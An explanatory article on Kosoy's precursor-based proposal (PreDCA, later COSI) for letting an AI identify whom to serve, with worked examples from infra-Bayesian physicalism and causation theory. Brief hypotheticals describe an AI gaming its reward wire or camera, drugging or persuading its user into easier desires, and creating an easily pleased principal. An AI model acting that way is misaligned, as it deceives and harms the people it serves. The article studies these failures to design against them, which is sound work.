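# Defining who an AI should serve by who could have prevented its creation

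## What is the problem of telling an AI whom to serve?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system pursue the goals of the people it works for. Most research in the field is on how a machine could learn those goals and how to stop it from pursuing something that merely resembles them. Another problem is specifying whose goals the AI should pursue. Designers usually do this by hand, for instance by declaring that one input channel carries the commands of "the user". A few researchers in agent foundations, the attempt to explain mathematically what an agent is, have instead looked for a definition of the user that the AI could apply to the world by itself.

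Suppose a developer, Ada, writes and runs a program, G. She wants G to serve her. G builds a model of the world from its inputs, and a good model will include Ada, along with her colleague Ben, about eight billion other people, animals and many other programs. Something in G's design must determine which part of that model is Ada.

### Why the obvious labels go wrong

If Ada types her name into G's configuration file, the file contains only a string of letters, and G has to infer which person it refers to from other evidence, such as account records and messages that open with "this is Ada". Whoever controls that evidence controls what the name refers to. If Ben writes from Ada's account for a month, the best match for "the person my inputs call Ada" may well be Ben.

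A camera pointed at Ada's chair has a different weakness. From the pixels it receives, G might learn to serve Ada, to serve whoever sits in the chair, or to produce certain patterns of pixels, which it could do more easily by putting a photograph in front of the lens. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a similar problem. If engineers connect a person's muscles to sensors and send the signals to an AI, it is unclear whether the AI ends up with a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors. Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician behind most of the work on this question, raises two further difficulties in the same place. The first is deciding what counts as part of Ada. Her inputs and outputs could be the light on her retina and the contraction of her muscles, or the voltages at the surface of her brain, and they may or may not include her inner monologue. The second is that a record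 of what Ada did doesn't show what she would have done in situations that never came up, and G needs to know this to act for her in new ones.

Reward signals fail because they do not distinguish pleasing a person from triggering the signal. Suppose Ada presses a button whenever G pleases her, and each press sends a 1 down a wire. G might acquire the goal "Ada is pleased" or the goal "a 1 arrives on the wire". As long as only Ada can reach the button, and she presses it honestly, both goals fit every example in the record, so the record gives no reason to favour either. The goals diverge once G or Ben can reach the wire. More data of the same kind will not help, because only examples where the goals disagree could separate them, and Ada hopes those never occur.

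The problem also arises in the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent. Kosoy's programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI's goals are a function of what it directly observes, and its candidate theories of the world are programs that predict its inputs from its actions. These programs need not contain anything that corresponds to Ada, who appears to AIXI only as a pattern in its inputs. An agent of this kind cannot straightforwardly care about something it never observes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of the number of people who suffer from malaria.

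*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, replaces that picture with a view from outside. Its candidate theories jointly describe the physical world and the outputs of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a given world is running. G is then one program among many. Ada is too, if we accept that a person counts, for this purpose, as a running program. The rest of Kosoy's approach depends on that assumption.

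### The proposal and its appeal

Once G's model contains agents as well as inputs, G can use a rule that mentions neither names nor sensors: serve those without whose cooperation you would not exist. To apply it, G works out, for each agent in its model, whether that agent could have acted so that G's program never ran. Ada could have, by leaving the switch alone, but a child born after G first ran could not. Kosoy calls an agent who could have prevented G from running a *precursor*.

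The rule is attractive partly because it contains no description of human beings. In a December 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy described human values as a very narrow target, a collection of particular concerns, such as friendship and beauty, that came from accidents of evolution on one planet. Anyone who tried to write them down would get some of them wrong. By contrast, she thinks the relation between an agent and its goals is a general concept that applies to humans, aliens and machines, and that a short mathematical definition could capture it. G would use the definition to find Ada and then infer her goals from her, including those that came from evolutionary accidents.

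A fair objection is that an AI may easily form a simple concept in its beliefs without that concept becoming part of its goals, so the naturalness of "agent" and "goal" does little to put Ada's goals into G. Kosoy replies that the researchers would write the concept's definition into the design rather than wait for training to produce it. That is a good answer for an AI whose goals someone can specify directly, but not for neural networks trained as they are today, whose workings, as she told Petillo, nobody yet understands mathematically.

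*An anthropic principle for formulations of ai alignment*, a post that comes from research on formal verification, also aims to leave humans out of the definition. It identifies agents by their well-integrated computing power, on the grounds that any being able to confront the alignment problem has such power. Kosoy's rule instead relies on a historical relation to G.

The relation lies in the past, so G cannot alter it. An AI that serves "whatever Ada wants" has a reason to change Ada, since a person who wants very little is easy to satisfy. Under the precursor rule, changing her gains G nothing. If G drugs Ada or persuades her into new desires, the goals that count are still those of the earlier Ada, who could have prevented G. Even killing her would not change which programs were running before G started. The drawback is that if Ada honestly changes her mind next year, G has no direct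 reason to follow her new view, except so far as the earlier Ada would have wanted it to.

The rule also uses only facts about causes. If Ben steals Ada's password, clones her voice and sits in her chair, that doesn't change whether he could have prevented G's creation. He might still mislead G about the facts, for example by forging the logs that record who started it, but he would have to corrupt G's whole account of its origin, which is harder than sending one message under a false name.

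### The basic terms, with Ada and G

A *principal* is a person or group whose goals an AI is supposed to act on. Ada intends to be G's principal, and the question is whether G's rule selects her. The *user* is the agent G actually selects for that role.

Kosoy informally defined an *agent* to Petillo as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. Ada and G are agents, but the light switch is not. Kosoy wants to replace this description with a formal measure. Because that measure comes in degrees, somebody will have to decide how high a system must score to count as an agent, and whether a cat does.

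A *policy* π specifies an agent's action π(h) for every possible history h, where a history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Part of Ada's policy might be to switch G on if it passes its tests on Friday and delete it if it fails. Only one of those histories will occur, but the policy covers both. This is why it helps G to treat Ada as a program, since a program determines outputs even for inputs it never receives.

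A *hypothesis* is one candidate description of the whole world, to which G gives some weight. Say that under hypothesis 1, with weight 0.9, Ada wrote G, while under hypothesis 2, with weight 0.1, Ben wrote G and put Ada's name on it. G need not decide between them before it acts. In the 2023 version of the proposal it identifies a user separately within each hypothesis and then picks the policy with the highest weighted total,

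V(π) = w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Uᵢ(π) is how good the results of π are by the lights of the user in hypothesis i. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Ada and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 8 to whichever of them is the user. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the totals are 9 and 8, so G takes the plan that suits Ada. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the totals would be 7 and 8, and G would take the safer plan. The sum makes sense only if Ada's and Ben's scores share a scale, and it leaves out the uncertainty without probabilities that Kosoy and Appel's theory also allows.

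A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Under hypothesis 1, for example, if Ada had gone home on Friday without touching the switch, G's program would not have run. Lawyers use counterfactuals in the *but-for test* to decide whether a defendant caused an injury: A caused E if E would not have happened without A. By this test, Ada's flick of the switch caused the program to run, but the coffee she drank beforehand presumably did not.

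Kosoy's rule applies the same kind of test to everything an agent could have done, which makes it much more inclusive. Ben spent Friday at his desk and contributed nothing to G, but he could have pulled out the plug, and one such policy is enough to make him a precursor.

### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

Kosoy and Appel had already published the underlying theory when Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about it on 5 April 2022 for episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. Later that year, Kosoy outlined a way to use it for alignment, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). Within each hypothesis, G detects its own precursors and classifies them. If any is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, G rejects the hypothesis because it may describe a simulation whose operators want to steer G. Otherwise, G assists the human precursors by pursuing some combination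 of their goals.

The classification step is hard to reconcile with the claim that the approach needs no description of humans. Kosoy suggested that the step might use measures of intelligence and computing power, and perhaps a very rough model of humans from neuroscience. She called this step one of PreDCA's main weaknesses and said she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. She also acknowledged that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes.

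By 2023 the proposal had become Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines a superimitator as an agent that receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better, for instance because it has faster hardware. G would superimitate Ada, but only as she was before G began to influence her. It would identify her as the agent that had the tightest causal loop with G early in G's history, and would discard any hypothesis that did not contain exactly one such user.

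This was a larger change than the new name implies, because the steps Kosoy lists in 2023 include no check for precursors. The idea remains in a footnote on how to serve groups, where she speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among "all agents who could affect the creation of this or similar AI". So an objection to the precursor test applies directly to PreDCA, but it applies to the successor only if the successor brings the test back, whether for groups or to help identify the user.

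The current name, Computational Superimitation (COSI), appears in an undated note that Kosoy added to the 2023 article. A similar note renames infra-Bayesian physicalism "Formal Computational Realism". That theory still had its old name in the post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2 April 2025), which suggests that it was renamed later. The post addresses a defect in the original theory, which could not represent an agent who wants some computation not to happen. If Ada wished that nobody would ever simulate a mind in pain, G would have had to ignore the wish. In a later review of the 2023 article, Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the theory, and hence with the protocol. She now considers it apparently solved. In the same review, she said the article was still the best overview of her research programme. With its added notes, it remains the fullest account of COSI.

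The account of the protocol is informal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out three stages for the protocol: an informal model, a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and a model that someone could conceivably build. Kosoy placed it at the first stage and made work on it at best a second priority until the general theory of agents was much further along. Her later plans fit that ordering. Her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, presents the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. It lists superimitation as one candidate protocol, but the group mainly works on how learners exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own reasoning, and how several agents interact. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year. The application was for a third researcher's salary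 and raised nothing.

Kosoy hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or something developed from it. A critic feared that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had solved alignment and go ahead. In reply, speaking for herself and CORAL but not necessarily for Appel, she gave four conditions. The theory must be much more developed. Its assumptions must hold up in theory, which means reducing them to a simple core and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They must also hold up in practice, in small models whose internals researchers can examine. Finally, waiting longer must be infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

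The fourth condition depends on how fast other people move. In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy expected AI that threatens human survival to be decades away. If it arrives sooner, the fourth condition could hold long before the other three, and her answer does not cover that case. She did say that CORAL would support a global moratorium that bound CORAL too. Without one, she would not promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

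## How would an AI work out who could have prevented it?

PreDCA sets out a series of steps for G. For each hypothesis about the world, G finds the programs running in the world it describes, picks out the agents among them, and checks which agents could have kept G from running. It then classifies these agents, the precursors, infers their goals and chooses a policy that serves them. Kosoy offered these steps as mathematical definitions rather than as an algorithm. No machine could list every program running in the universe, so a working G would have to make educated guesses about what the definitions imply.

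### Describing the world

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a joint claim about what programs output and what the physical world is like. For the part about programs, Kosoy and Appel take a finite list R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A *computational universe* is an assignment of one output to every program on the list, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such assignments. A program that computes 7 × 9 outputs 63 in some of them and 42 in others. Nearly all of them are mathematically false, but G has not calculated everything and cannot tell which one is true. Even a program that would run forever is assigned an output, which does no harm because nothing in the world could ever contradict it.

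Φ is the set of histories that the physical world might have. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe particles and another fields. A hypothesis Θ determines which pairs (γ, φ) of a computational universe and a physical history are possible. It also attaches probabilities to them where it can, and otherwise leaves Knightian uncertainty, a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. Formally, Θ is a convex set of probability distributions over the pairs, except that the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one.

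Most of the useful information in a hypothesis is in how it pairs the results of computations with physical facts. Suppose Ada types 7 × 9 into a calculator. A good hypothesis pairs "the output is 63" with a display that reads 63, and "the output is 42" with a display that reads 42. Kosoy told Filan that the method would not work without such ties between computation and physics. G does not need to know the ties in advance, because it starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses, some with these ties and some without, and uses evidence to narrow them down.

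### Finding the programs that run

Under the bridge transform's counterfactual test, a world runs a program if a different output from that program would have made the world different. If 7 × 9 had been 42, Ada's display would have read 42, so her world runs that multiplication. A world does not run it if nobody there ever worked out the product or laid tiles in a seven-by-nine rectangle, because its physical history would be the same whatever the answer was.

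To express this, the transform adds a third item, α, to each pair (γ, φ). α is a set of computational universes that includes γ and whose members the physical history does not distinguish. A program is running if every member of α gives it the same output, because the world then fixes that output. If the members disagree, nothing in the world depends on the output. To keep α from being too large, the transform requires that replacing γ with any other member of α still gives a possibility that Θ allows.

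The test can have an intermediate result. Suppose a noisy device logs G's output correctly 90% of the time. If G outputs 0, the log reads 0 with probability 0.9, and if G outputs 1, the log reads 0 with probability 0.1. The largest difference in any event's probability between the two cases, called the total variation distance, is 0.8. Kosoy and Appel proved that for a single program with two outputs, the probability that the program is not running is at most one minus this distance, or 0.2 in this example.

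G can use the same test to find itself. G's program takes a history as input and returns an action, and G knows its own source code. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing red, then supposes that it would raise its right hand instead. If the world differs between the two cases, the world is running the agent's program with a red room as input. Here, "G does not exist" therefore means that no physical fact depends on what G would output.

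The result shows only whether a program is running, not how many copies of it there are. Kosoy defended this by arguing that there is no principled place to draw the line between one copy and two. Two servers in different rooms running the same AI look like two copies, but it is less clear whether there are two when the servers stand side by side, or when one machine calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In the precursor test, an agent must therefore be able to prevent every copy of G, since one is enough for the program to be running.

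### Picking out the agents

Most running programs have no goals worth serving. Kosoy and Appel therefore measure how hard it would be to match a program's results by chance. Take a program H, the policy H* that it implements, and a utility function U, which gives higher numbers to better results. Draw a policy π at random from a baseline distribution ξ. Then

g(H | U) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ}[U(π) ≥ U(H*)].

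If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as H, as measured by U, g is 10. If half do, g is 1. The utilities are expected values under a prior over possible worlds, so a program does not score highly by suiting one particular world.

Every program is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what it does, so g needs a penalty for contrived goals. The penalty is K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. H counts as more of an agent the higher it can score on g(H | U) − K(U), and G gives each candidate goal a weight

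Pr[U] ∝ 2^(g(H | U) − K(U)).

Suppose Ada scores g = 30 on a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, and g = 40 on a more complex goal that takes 45. Subtracting the description lengths gives net scores of 10 and −5, so the simpler goal gets 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as much weight.

Whether the penalty works depends on the baseline. Suppose Ada's program takes 1,000 bits to write down and covers 5,000 yes-or-no situations. If the baseline makes every policy equally likely, a random one matches hers with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The goal "act exactly as Ada's program does" then has g = 5,000 and a penalty of only about 1,000, so its net score is about 4,000, which may well beat any goal that Ada really has. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. Under this baseline, her exact policy has a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so g falls to about 1,000 and the goal's net score falls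 to about zero.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If an experimenter swaps the odds for the cheese and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

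The method also distinguishes goals from means. The mouse's policy responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If that connection were cut, its policy would no longer respond to the ice, but its interest in the cheese does not depend on any further effect of having it. An algorithm given the results of enough such experiments can therefore identify the decisions in a system and what each one is for.

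Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier definition on which an agent is a system whose behaviour one can describe briefly by naming a goal. Their first objection is that the definition fails when there are only a few possible behaviours, because there is nothing left to compress. Their second is that it depends only on what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to do the right thing may qualify. Kosoy's measure largely avoids the second problem because it scores a whole policy across many possible worlds. It is more vulnerable to the first, since an agent with a single yes-or-no choice has a g of about 1 under an even baseline, and hardly any goal is short enough to leave a positive score.

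The two definitions can also give different answers about who built G. Suppose that a trained program whose policy no longer changes wrote G's code. By Kosoy's measure, that program could itself be an agent. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny this, because the program cannot adapt, but they would count the training process that produced it as an agent. Similarly, they say a thermostat is not an agent alone, but is one together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. This approach has some appeal for choosing a principal, because it traces a tool back to its makers, but it does not settle which of the makers' goals G should serve.

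Adaptation is also harder to test in Ada than in a mouse. G cannot change the consequences of Ada's past choices, so it would have to run the experiments inside its own hypotheses. A summary by the same team, also titled *Discovering Agents*, adds that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller chose. One reader objected there that a decision rule is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can set it directly and it shows only in behaviour. The objection seems too strong for G's purposes, because a hypothesis that predicts Ada well has to include some account of how she decides. Still, the reliability of the test depends on how good that account is.

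### The definition of a precursor

Once it has a list of agents, G applies Kosoy's definition to each. An agent H is a precursor of G in Θ if H has some policy σ such that, on the supposition that H follows σ, G's source code does not run. In symbols,

H is a precursor of G in Θ ⇔ there is a σ such that G ∉ Run(Θ | H follows σ),

where Run stands for the programs that are running according to the bridge transform. The supposition is a hard counterfactual. G deletes from Θ every possibility in which H departs from σ, keeps the rest, and checks whether its own program still makes a difference to the world. This works only while Θ leaves H's choice open.

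The clause "there is a σ" makes the definition broad, because the policy σ does not have to be likely, sensible or in character. Even if Ada spent ten years longing to build G, she is a precursor because of a policy she would never have considered. Ben also qualifies under this clause, because he could have pulled out the plug.

### A world with four possibilities

Suppose Ada's program outputs either *build* or *refrain*, and G's program outputs 0 or 1. We assume that Ada is an agent because, as we saw, one choice gives too little evidence to apply the measure. The physical world consists of a single record. If Ada builds G, the record shows G's output, and if she refrains, it is blank. The hypothesis allows four combinations of outputs and assigns them no probabilities.

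| Ada's output | G's output | Record | Outputs that the record fixes | Is G running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| build | 0 | 0 | Ada's and G's | yes |
| build | 1 | 1 | Ada's and G's | yes |
| refrain | 0 | blank | Ada's only | no |
| refrain | 1 | blank | Ada's only | no |

G has an output even in the last two rows, where nobody built it, because what a program would return is a mathematical fact. Similarly, 7 × 9 is 63 whether or not anyone multiplies the numbers.

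To test Ada, G first supposes that she outputs *build*. This leaves the first two rows, where the record is 0 in one and 1 in the other. G's output changes the record, so G is running. Then G supposes that she outputs *refrain*. This leaves the last two rows, where the record is blank. The set α contains both (refrain, 0) and (refrain, 1), which differ in G's output, so G is not running. Ada has a policy under which G does not run, so she is a precursor.

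Ada's own program is running in all four rows. The record is blank if and only if she refrains, so it always reveals her choice. Kosoy and Appel also proved that the order of the steps makes no difference in their original theory. G can delete the rows first and then apply the bridge transform, or do it the other way round and narrow the sets α to match.

The result depends on the hypothesis not assigning probabilities to the rows. Suppose it gave each row a probability of exactly ¼. Switching G's output from 1 to 0 in the last row would then put a total probability of ½ on the combination of *refrain*, 0 and a blank record. The hypothesis allows only ¼ there, so the switch fails the check on α, α shrinks to a single member, and G counts as running in a world where nobody built it. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities in general, more or less every program counts as running all the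 time. G can work out whether the world runs a program only if its uncertainty about the program's output is Knightian.

### Agents that depend on G

Kosoy notes that the definition prevents any agent G creates from qualifying as its precursor. Otherwise, G could create a principal that is easy to please. Suppose G launches a helper program, C, if it outputs 1 and does nothing if it outputs 0. G has not yet settled on a policy when it looks for precursors, so the hypothesis still contains both cases. In the worlds where G outputs 0, nothing depends on what C would output. The hypothesis therefore doesn't guarantee that C runs, so C is not among the agents that G tests.

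Taken literally, this reasoning may exclude too much. Suppose Ada launched an earlier AI, and that AI wrote G but could have refused. If the hypothesis leaves open whether Ada would launch the earlier AI, it also leaves open whether that AI would run. The argument that removed C would then remove the earlier AI too, even though that AI could have prevented G and G has no influence over whether that AI exists. The same would apply to a colleague of Ada's who was also her son. G could avoid this by assuming Ada's actual choices before looking for other agents, but Kosoy's short definition doesn't include that step.

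### What changed in 2025

The "no" in the last column of the table is a stronger claim than the original theory allowed. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform could establish that a program was running, but it could never rule this out. They designed it this way because a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on further programs, and they wanted such discoveries to narrow G's uncertainty and never widen it. So in the *refrain* rows, the original transform also allows smaller versions of α that contain only one computational universe, in which G is running. Under that theory, "G does not run" in the definition of a precursor could only mean that G was no longer guaranteed to run.

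*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces this "liberal" transform with a "conservative" one. The new transform starts from the largest versions of α that the old one allows, which are those that attribute the fewest facts about computations to the world. It then adds only the possibilities that the theory's consistency rules require. Kosoy informally reads this as meaning that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The blank record contains no such reason in G's case, so the table's entry can now be "no". The change was mainly meant to let an AI have goals that include preventing some computations, but it also makes the precursor test give the result that its wording requires.

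The drawback is that learning more can now allow a conclusion that was previously ruled out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small example with one program, two possible outputs and one physical state. Under the vaguest hypothesis, either output is possible, the physical state is the same in both cases, and the program does not count as running under the conservative transform. A special case of that hypothesis, in which the output is certainly 1, leaves only one computational universe, so the program counts as running. Whether G counts as running can therefore depend on how specific a hypothesis is about its output.

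A theorem in the 2025 work directly supports the precursor test. If one program runs exactly when another gives a certain output, the other must also be running, at least in part. In the table, G runs exactly when Ada outputs *build*, so Ada must be running. An agent that exists nowhere cannot decide whether G runs. The theorem also gives another reason to exclude C. If C runs exactly when G outputs 1, then G is running in every possibility the hypothesis allows, so no policy of C's could have prevented G from running.

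Even with the new theory, Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not. This matters more here than in most uses of the theory, because the precursor test depends on a world without G, which G will never observe. G's belief that Ada could have prevented it has to come from a general model of the world that has been confirmed on other matters. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. There is not yet a proof that a physicalist agent's losses from not knowing the true hypothesis stay within a certain limit, and such proofs are essential to Kosoy's case that an agent is safe.

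### Programs the world runs and programs it has information about

Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA, argued that the bridge transform doesn't find the programs that a world runs. In his example, two programs investigate the same formal system, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. One tries to prove the system consistent by searching for a model of it, and the other tries to derive a contradiction. If one succeeds, the other cannot. Suppose that somebody runs only the first. G accounts for this mathematical connection, so changing the second program's supposed output also changes the first's, and with it the world. The second program therefore passes the test even though nobody has run it. Soto concluded that the test picks out programs whose outputs the universe has information about. He added that a similar example is possible with programs that always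 halt.

The same thing can happen to Ada. We can define a program, Anti-Ada, that outputs *refrain* whenever Ada outputs *build*, and *build* whenever she outputs *refrain*. Nobody runs Anti-Ada, but the record in the table fixes its output just as it fixes hers. If Anti-Ada had output *build*, Ada would have refrained and G would not be running. So Anti-Ada passes the precursor test if it qualifies as an agent.

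Kosoy accepts part of this. If she knew that a program was functionally equivalent to an uploaded human, she would regard it as an uploaded human too. Soto raised a harder case, in which program P searches for a model of a theory. Program Q simulates a person in a room with a computer that gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and Q outputs whether the person screamed. The outputs of P and Q are logically related, so it might seem that running P alone creates a suffering person.

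Kosoy replied that a world containing the person would also fix many other outputs, namely everything the person does along the way. A world that runs only P fixes a single bit. Rearranging P can't supply the missing information, so the bridge transform will not report the person as running. Soto accepted this answer.

This answer works well for people. G should be looking for the program that responds to everything Ada sees and hears, and one bit about a formal system does not contain that program. But the answer does not rule out any program that carries the same information as Ada in another form, including Anti-Ada. Soto had doubted that anyone could repair the test without substantially changing the framework, and the 2025 theory includes no attempt to do so. By Kosoy's account, its conditions roughly require, among other things, that if two programs are logically equivalent, one runs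 if and only if the other does.

How much this matters for choosing a principal depends on the goals that G finds in the duplicates. A program equivalent to Ada has the same policy and should come out with the same goals, so the main danger is that G counts her more than once. Anti-Ada's outputs are the reverse of Ada's, but so are their effects, since its *refrain* goes with G being built. If G takes this reversal into account, it should find Ada's goals in Anti-Ada as well. If G instead judges Anti-Ada as though *build* meant building, it could infer nearly the opposite of Ada's goals. Someone would need to prove that the agency measure avoids this second result.

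### From precursors to a plan

G next classifies each of its precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. The benign precursors are humans, and the irrelevant ones include animals and earlier AIs. G rejects any hypothesis that includes a malign precursor.

It then infers the humans' goals from the weights 2^(g − K). Many programs are consistent with what Ada did, so G models her as the one that scores highest as an agent. Because people pursue their goals imperfectly, several goals will usually fit the same person. Kosoy suspected that G could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a cautious rule.

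Finally, G combines the goals of the human precursors within each hypothesis and looks for a policy that does well across hypotheses. It can use a weighted sum, like the one used to choose between Ada's plan and the safer one. Kosoy's alternative is a vote on G's policy in which each hypothesis gets votes in proportion to its prior probability. The voting rule, called maximal lotteries, can select a random mixture of policies. With a vote, G does not have to compare Ada's satisfaction under one hypothesis with Ben's under another, but it still has to weigh them against each other when both people are precursors in the same world.

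## Who counts if someone else would have built the AI anyway?

In the world with four possibilities, G ran if and only if Ada chose to build it. Now suppose Ben has the same code and is just as keen to run it. If Ada doesn't start G, Ben may start it himself, in which case her refusal would not have prevented it from running. Philosophers know this kind of case well because it is a problem for every attempt to define a cause by the but-for test.

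Much of the modern debate goes back to David Lewis. In *Causation* (1973), he accepted that any event that passes the but-for test is a cause, but denied that every cause passes it, because a backup may be ready to produce the same effect if the actual cause fails.

### Five ways for G to start

Structural equations make it easier to compare such cases. Let a = 1 if Ada starts G and 0 if not, and define b the same way for Ben. Let g = 1 if G's program runs and 0 if not. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". To find out what would have happened without Ada's act, we set a to 0, keep the other equations unchanged and recalculate g.

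If Ada and Ben must both turn a key to start G, either of them could have prevented G by not turning their key. In overdetermination, they both start G at the same moment, and either start would have been enough. In early preemption, Ben watches Ada, ready to start G if she doesn't, and goes home when he sees her start it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) has a version with two assassins, one of whom doesn't fire when he sees the other pull her trigger.

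In late preemption, Ada and Ben both begin installing G, Ada's installation finishes first, and the system then cancels Ben's. In the usual example, from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. In double prevention, a saboteur sets out to cut the cable to Ada's switch and a guard stops him.

| Case | Equations | What happened | Who passes the but-for test |
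|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | g = a ∧ b | a = b = 1 | Ada and Ben |
| Overdetermination | g = a ∨ b | a = b = 1 | nobody |
| Early preemption | b = ¬a; g = a ∨ b | a = 1, b = 0 | nobody |
| Late preemption | x = a; y = b ∧ ¬x; g = x ∨ y | a = b = 1, x = 1, y = 0 | nobody |
| Double prevention | t = s ∧ ¬d; g = a ∧ ¬t | a = s = d = 1, t = 0 | Ada and the guard |

Here x and y indicate whether Ada's and Ben's installations finish, s whether the saboteur sets out, d whether the guard acts, and t whether the saboteur cuts the cable. In late preemption, setting a to 0 makes x = 0. Nothing then cancels Ben's installation, so y = 1 and G still runs. G also runs if b is set to 0, because Ada's installation finishes. The test therefore gives G no principal in three of the five cases, although somebody deliberately started G in each of those three.

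The guard's success in the last case is more controversial. In Hall's version, Suzy is flying a bomber while Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy who would have attacked her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet nothing physical connects the two. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production, and that Billy's shot has only the first to the bombing. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that the best-known theoretical arguments against treating double prevention as causation apply to only one kind of it, which he calls blocking. Kosoy's rule requires only dependence. Ada may not mind if G serves a guard she hired, but by the same reasoning G would also have to serve a police officer who happened to stop the saboteur for speeding.

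### Lewis's repairs

Lewis handled early preemption by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first. Suppose Ada presses the switch at 4:59, Ben sees this and leaves at 5:00, and G's files load on Ada's machine at 5:01. Without Ada's press, the files would not have loaded there. Ben had gone by then, so if they had not loaded, G would not have run. So a chain leads from Ada to G, but none leads from Ben. This argument works only if we don't reason backwards from the files failing to load to the conclusion that Ada left the switch alone and Ben stayed.

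This answer fails for late preemption. Ben's installation continues until Ada's has finished, so his would have finished whichever step of hers we removed. Lewis (1986) acknowledged in *Postscripts to "Causation"* that such cases are common. He came to favour a repair that counts Ada's installation as a cause because G would depend on the same process in most other surroundings, for instance if Ben were absent.

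David Lewis set overdetermination aside in 1973 because he had no firm intuitions about it. He later took up Martin Bunzl's observation that two sufficient causes often produce an intermediate event that neither would have produced alone. If Ada and Ben close two switches at once, a relay may receive a stronger current than either switch would have sent. That current depends on both of them, and G depends on the current, so a chain of dependence runs from each of them to G. But G depends on the current only if the alternative is no current at all, because a slightly weaker current would still have started G.

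Kosoy's definition contains neither chains nor these repairs. Under her definition, all that matters is whether G's program would have run.

### Testing whole policies

The but-for test changes one act at a time, but Kosoy's definition covers whole policies, and Ada's include leaving the switch alone and then wiping Ben's disk. Let w = 1 if Ada wipes Ben's disk and v = 1 if Ben wipes hers. The equation for overdetermination becomes

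g = (a ∧ ¬v) ∨ (b ∧ ¬w),

where in fact a = b = 1 and v = w = 0. Setting a to 0 leaves g at 1, but setting a to 0 and w to 1 makes g = 0. Ada is therefore a precursor after all. She qualifies in both preemption cases for the same reason, since she could have refrained and also sabotaged Ben.

Ben now qualifies in early preemption too, although all he did was watch. He could have wiped Ada's disk before she reached the switch. If an electrician at the local substation could have cut the power, the equation needs another factor:

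g = p ∧ [(a ∧ ¬v) ∨ (b ∧ ¬w)],

where p = 1 unless she cuts it. Setting p to 0 stops G whatever Ada and Ben do, so the electrician is a precursor even if she has never heard of them. The saboteur can pass as well. His actual attempt made no difference, but he might have come on a day when the guard was off duty. G would then count a man who tried to prevent it among the people it serves. PreDCA's classification step would not remove him, because it treats humans as benign.

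These results also depend on what G assumes about everyone else, which the short definition doesn't state. Suppose G's hypothesis leaves both Ada's and Ben's choices open. When G supposes that Ada refrains, Ben still starts it in some of the remaining possibilities but not in others. If G must be absent from all of them, Ada counts only if she has a policy that prevents G whatever Ben does. The electrician doesn't count under this requirement if somebody else might have restored the power. If one possibility without G is enough, everyone counts, even a shepherd who never came near a computer, because there were possibilities without G before G supposed anything about him.

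It seems more sensible to test each person while holding everyone else's actual policies fixed, rather than their actual actions. The two approaches give different results in early preemption, where Ben in fact started nothing. If G holds Ben's actions fixed, he still starts nothing when Ada refrains, so she passes just by refraining. If G holds his policy fixed, he steps in when Ada refrains, so she has to stop him as well. The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation use a more careful version of holding actions fixed.

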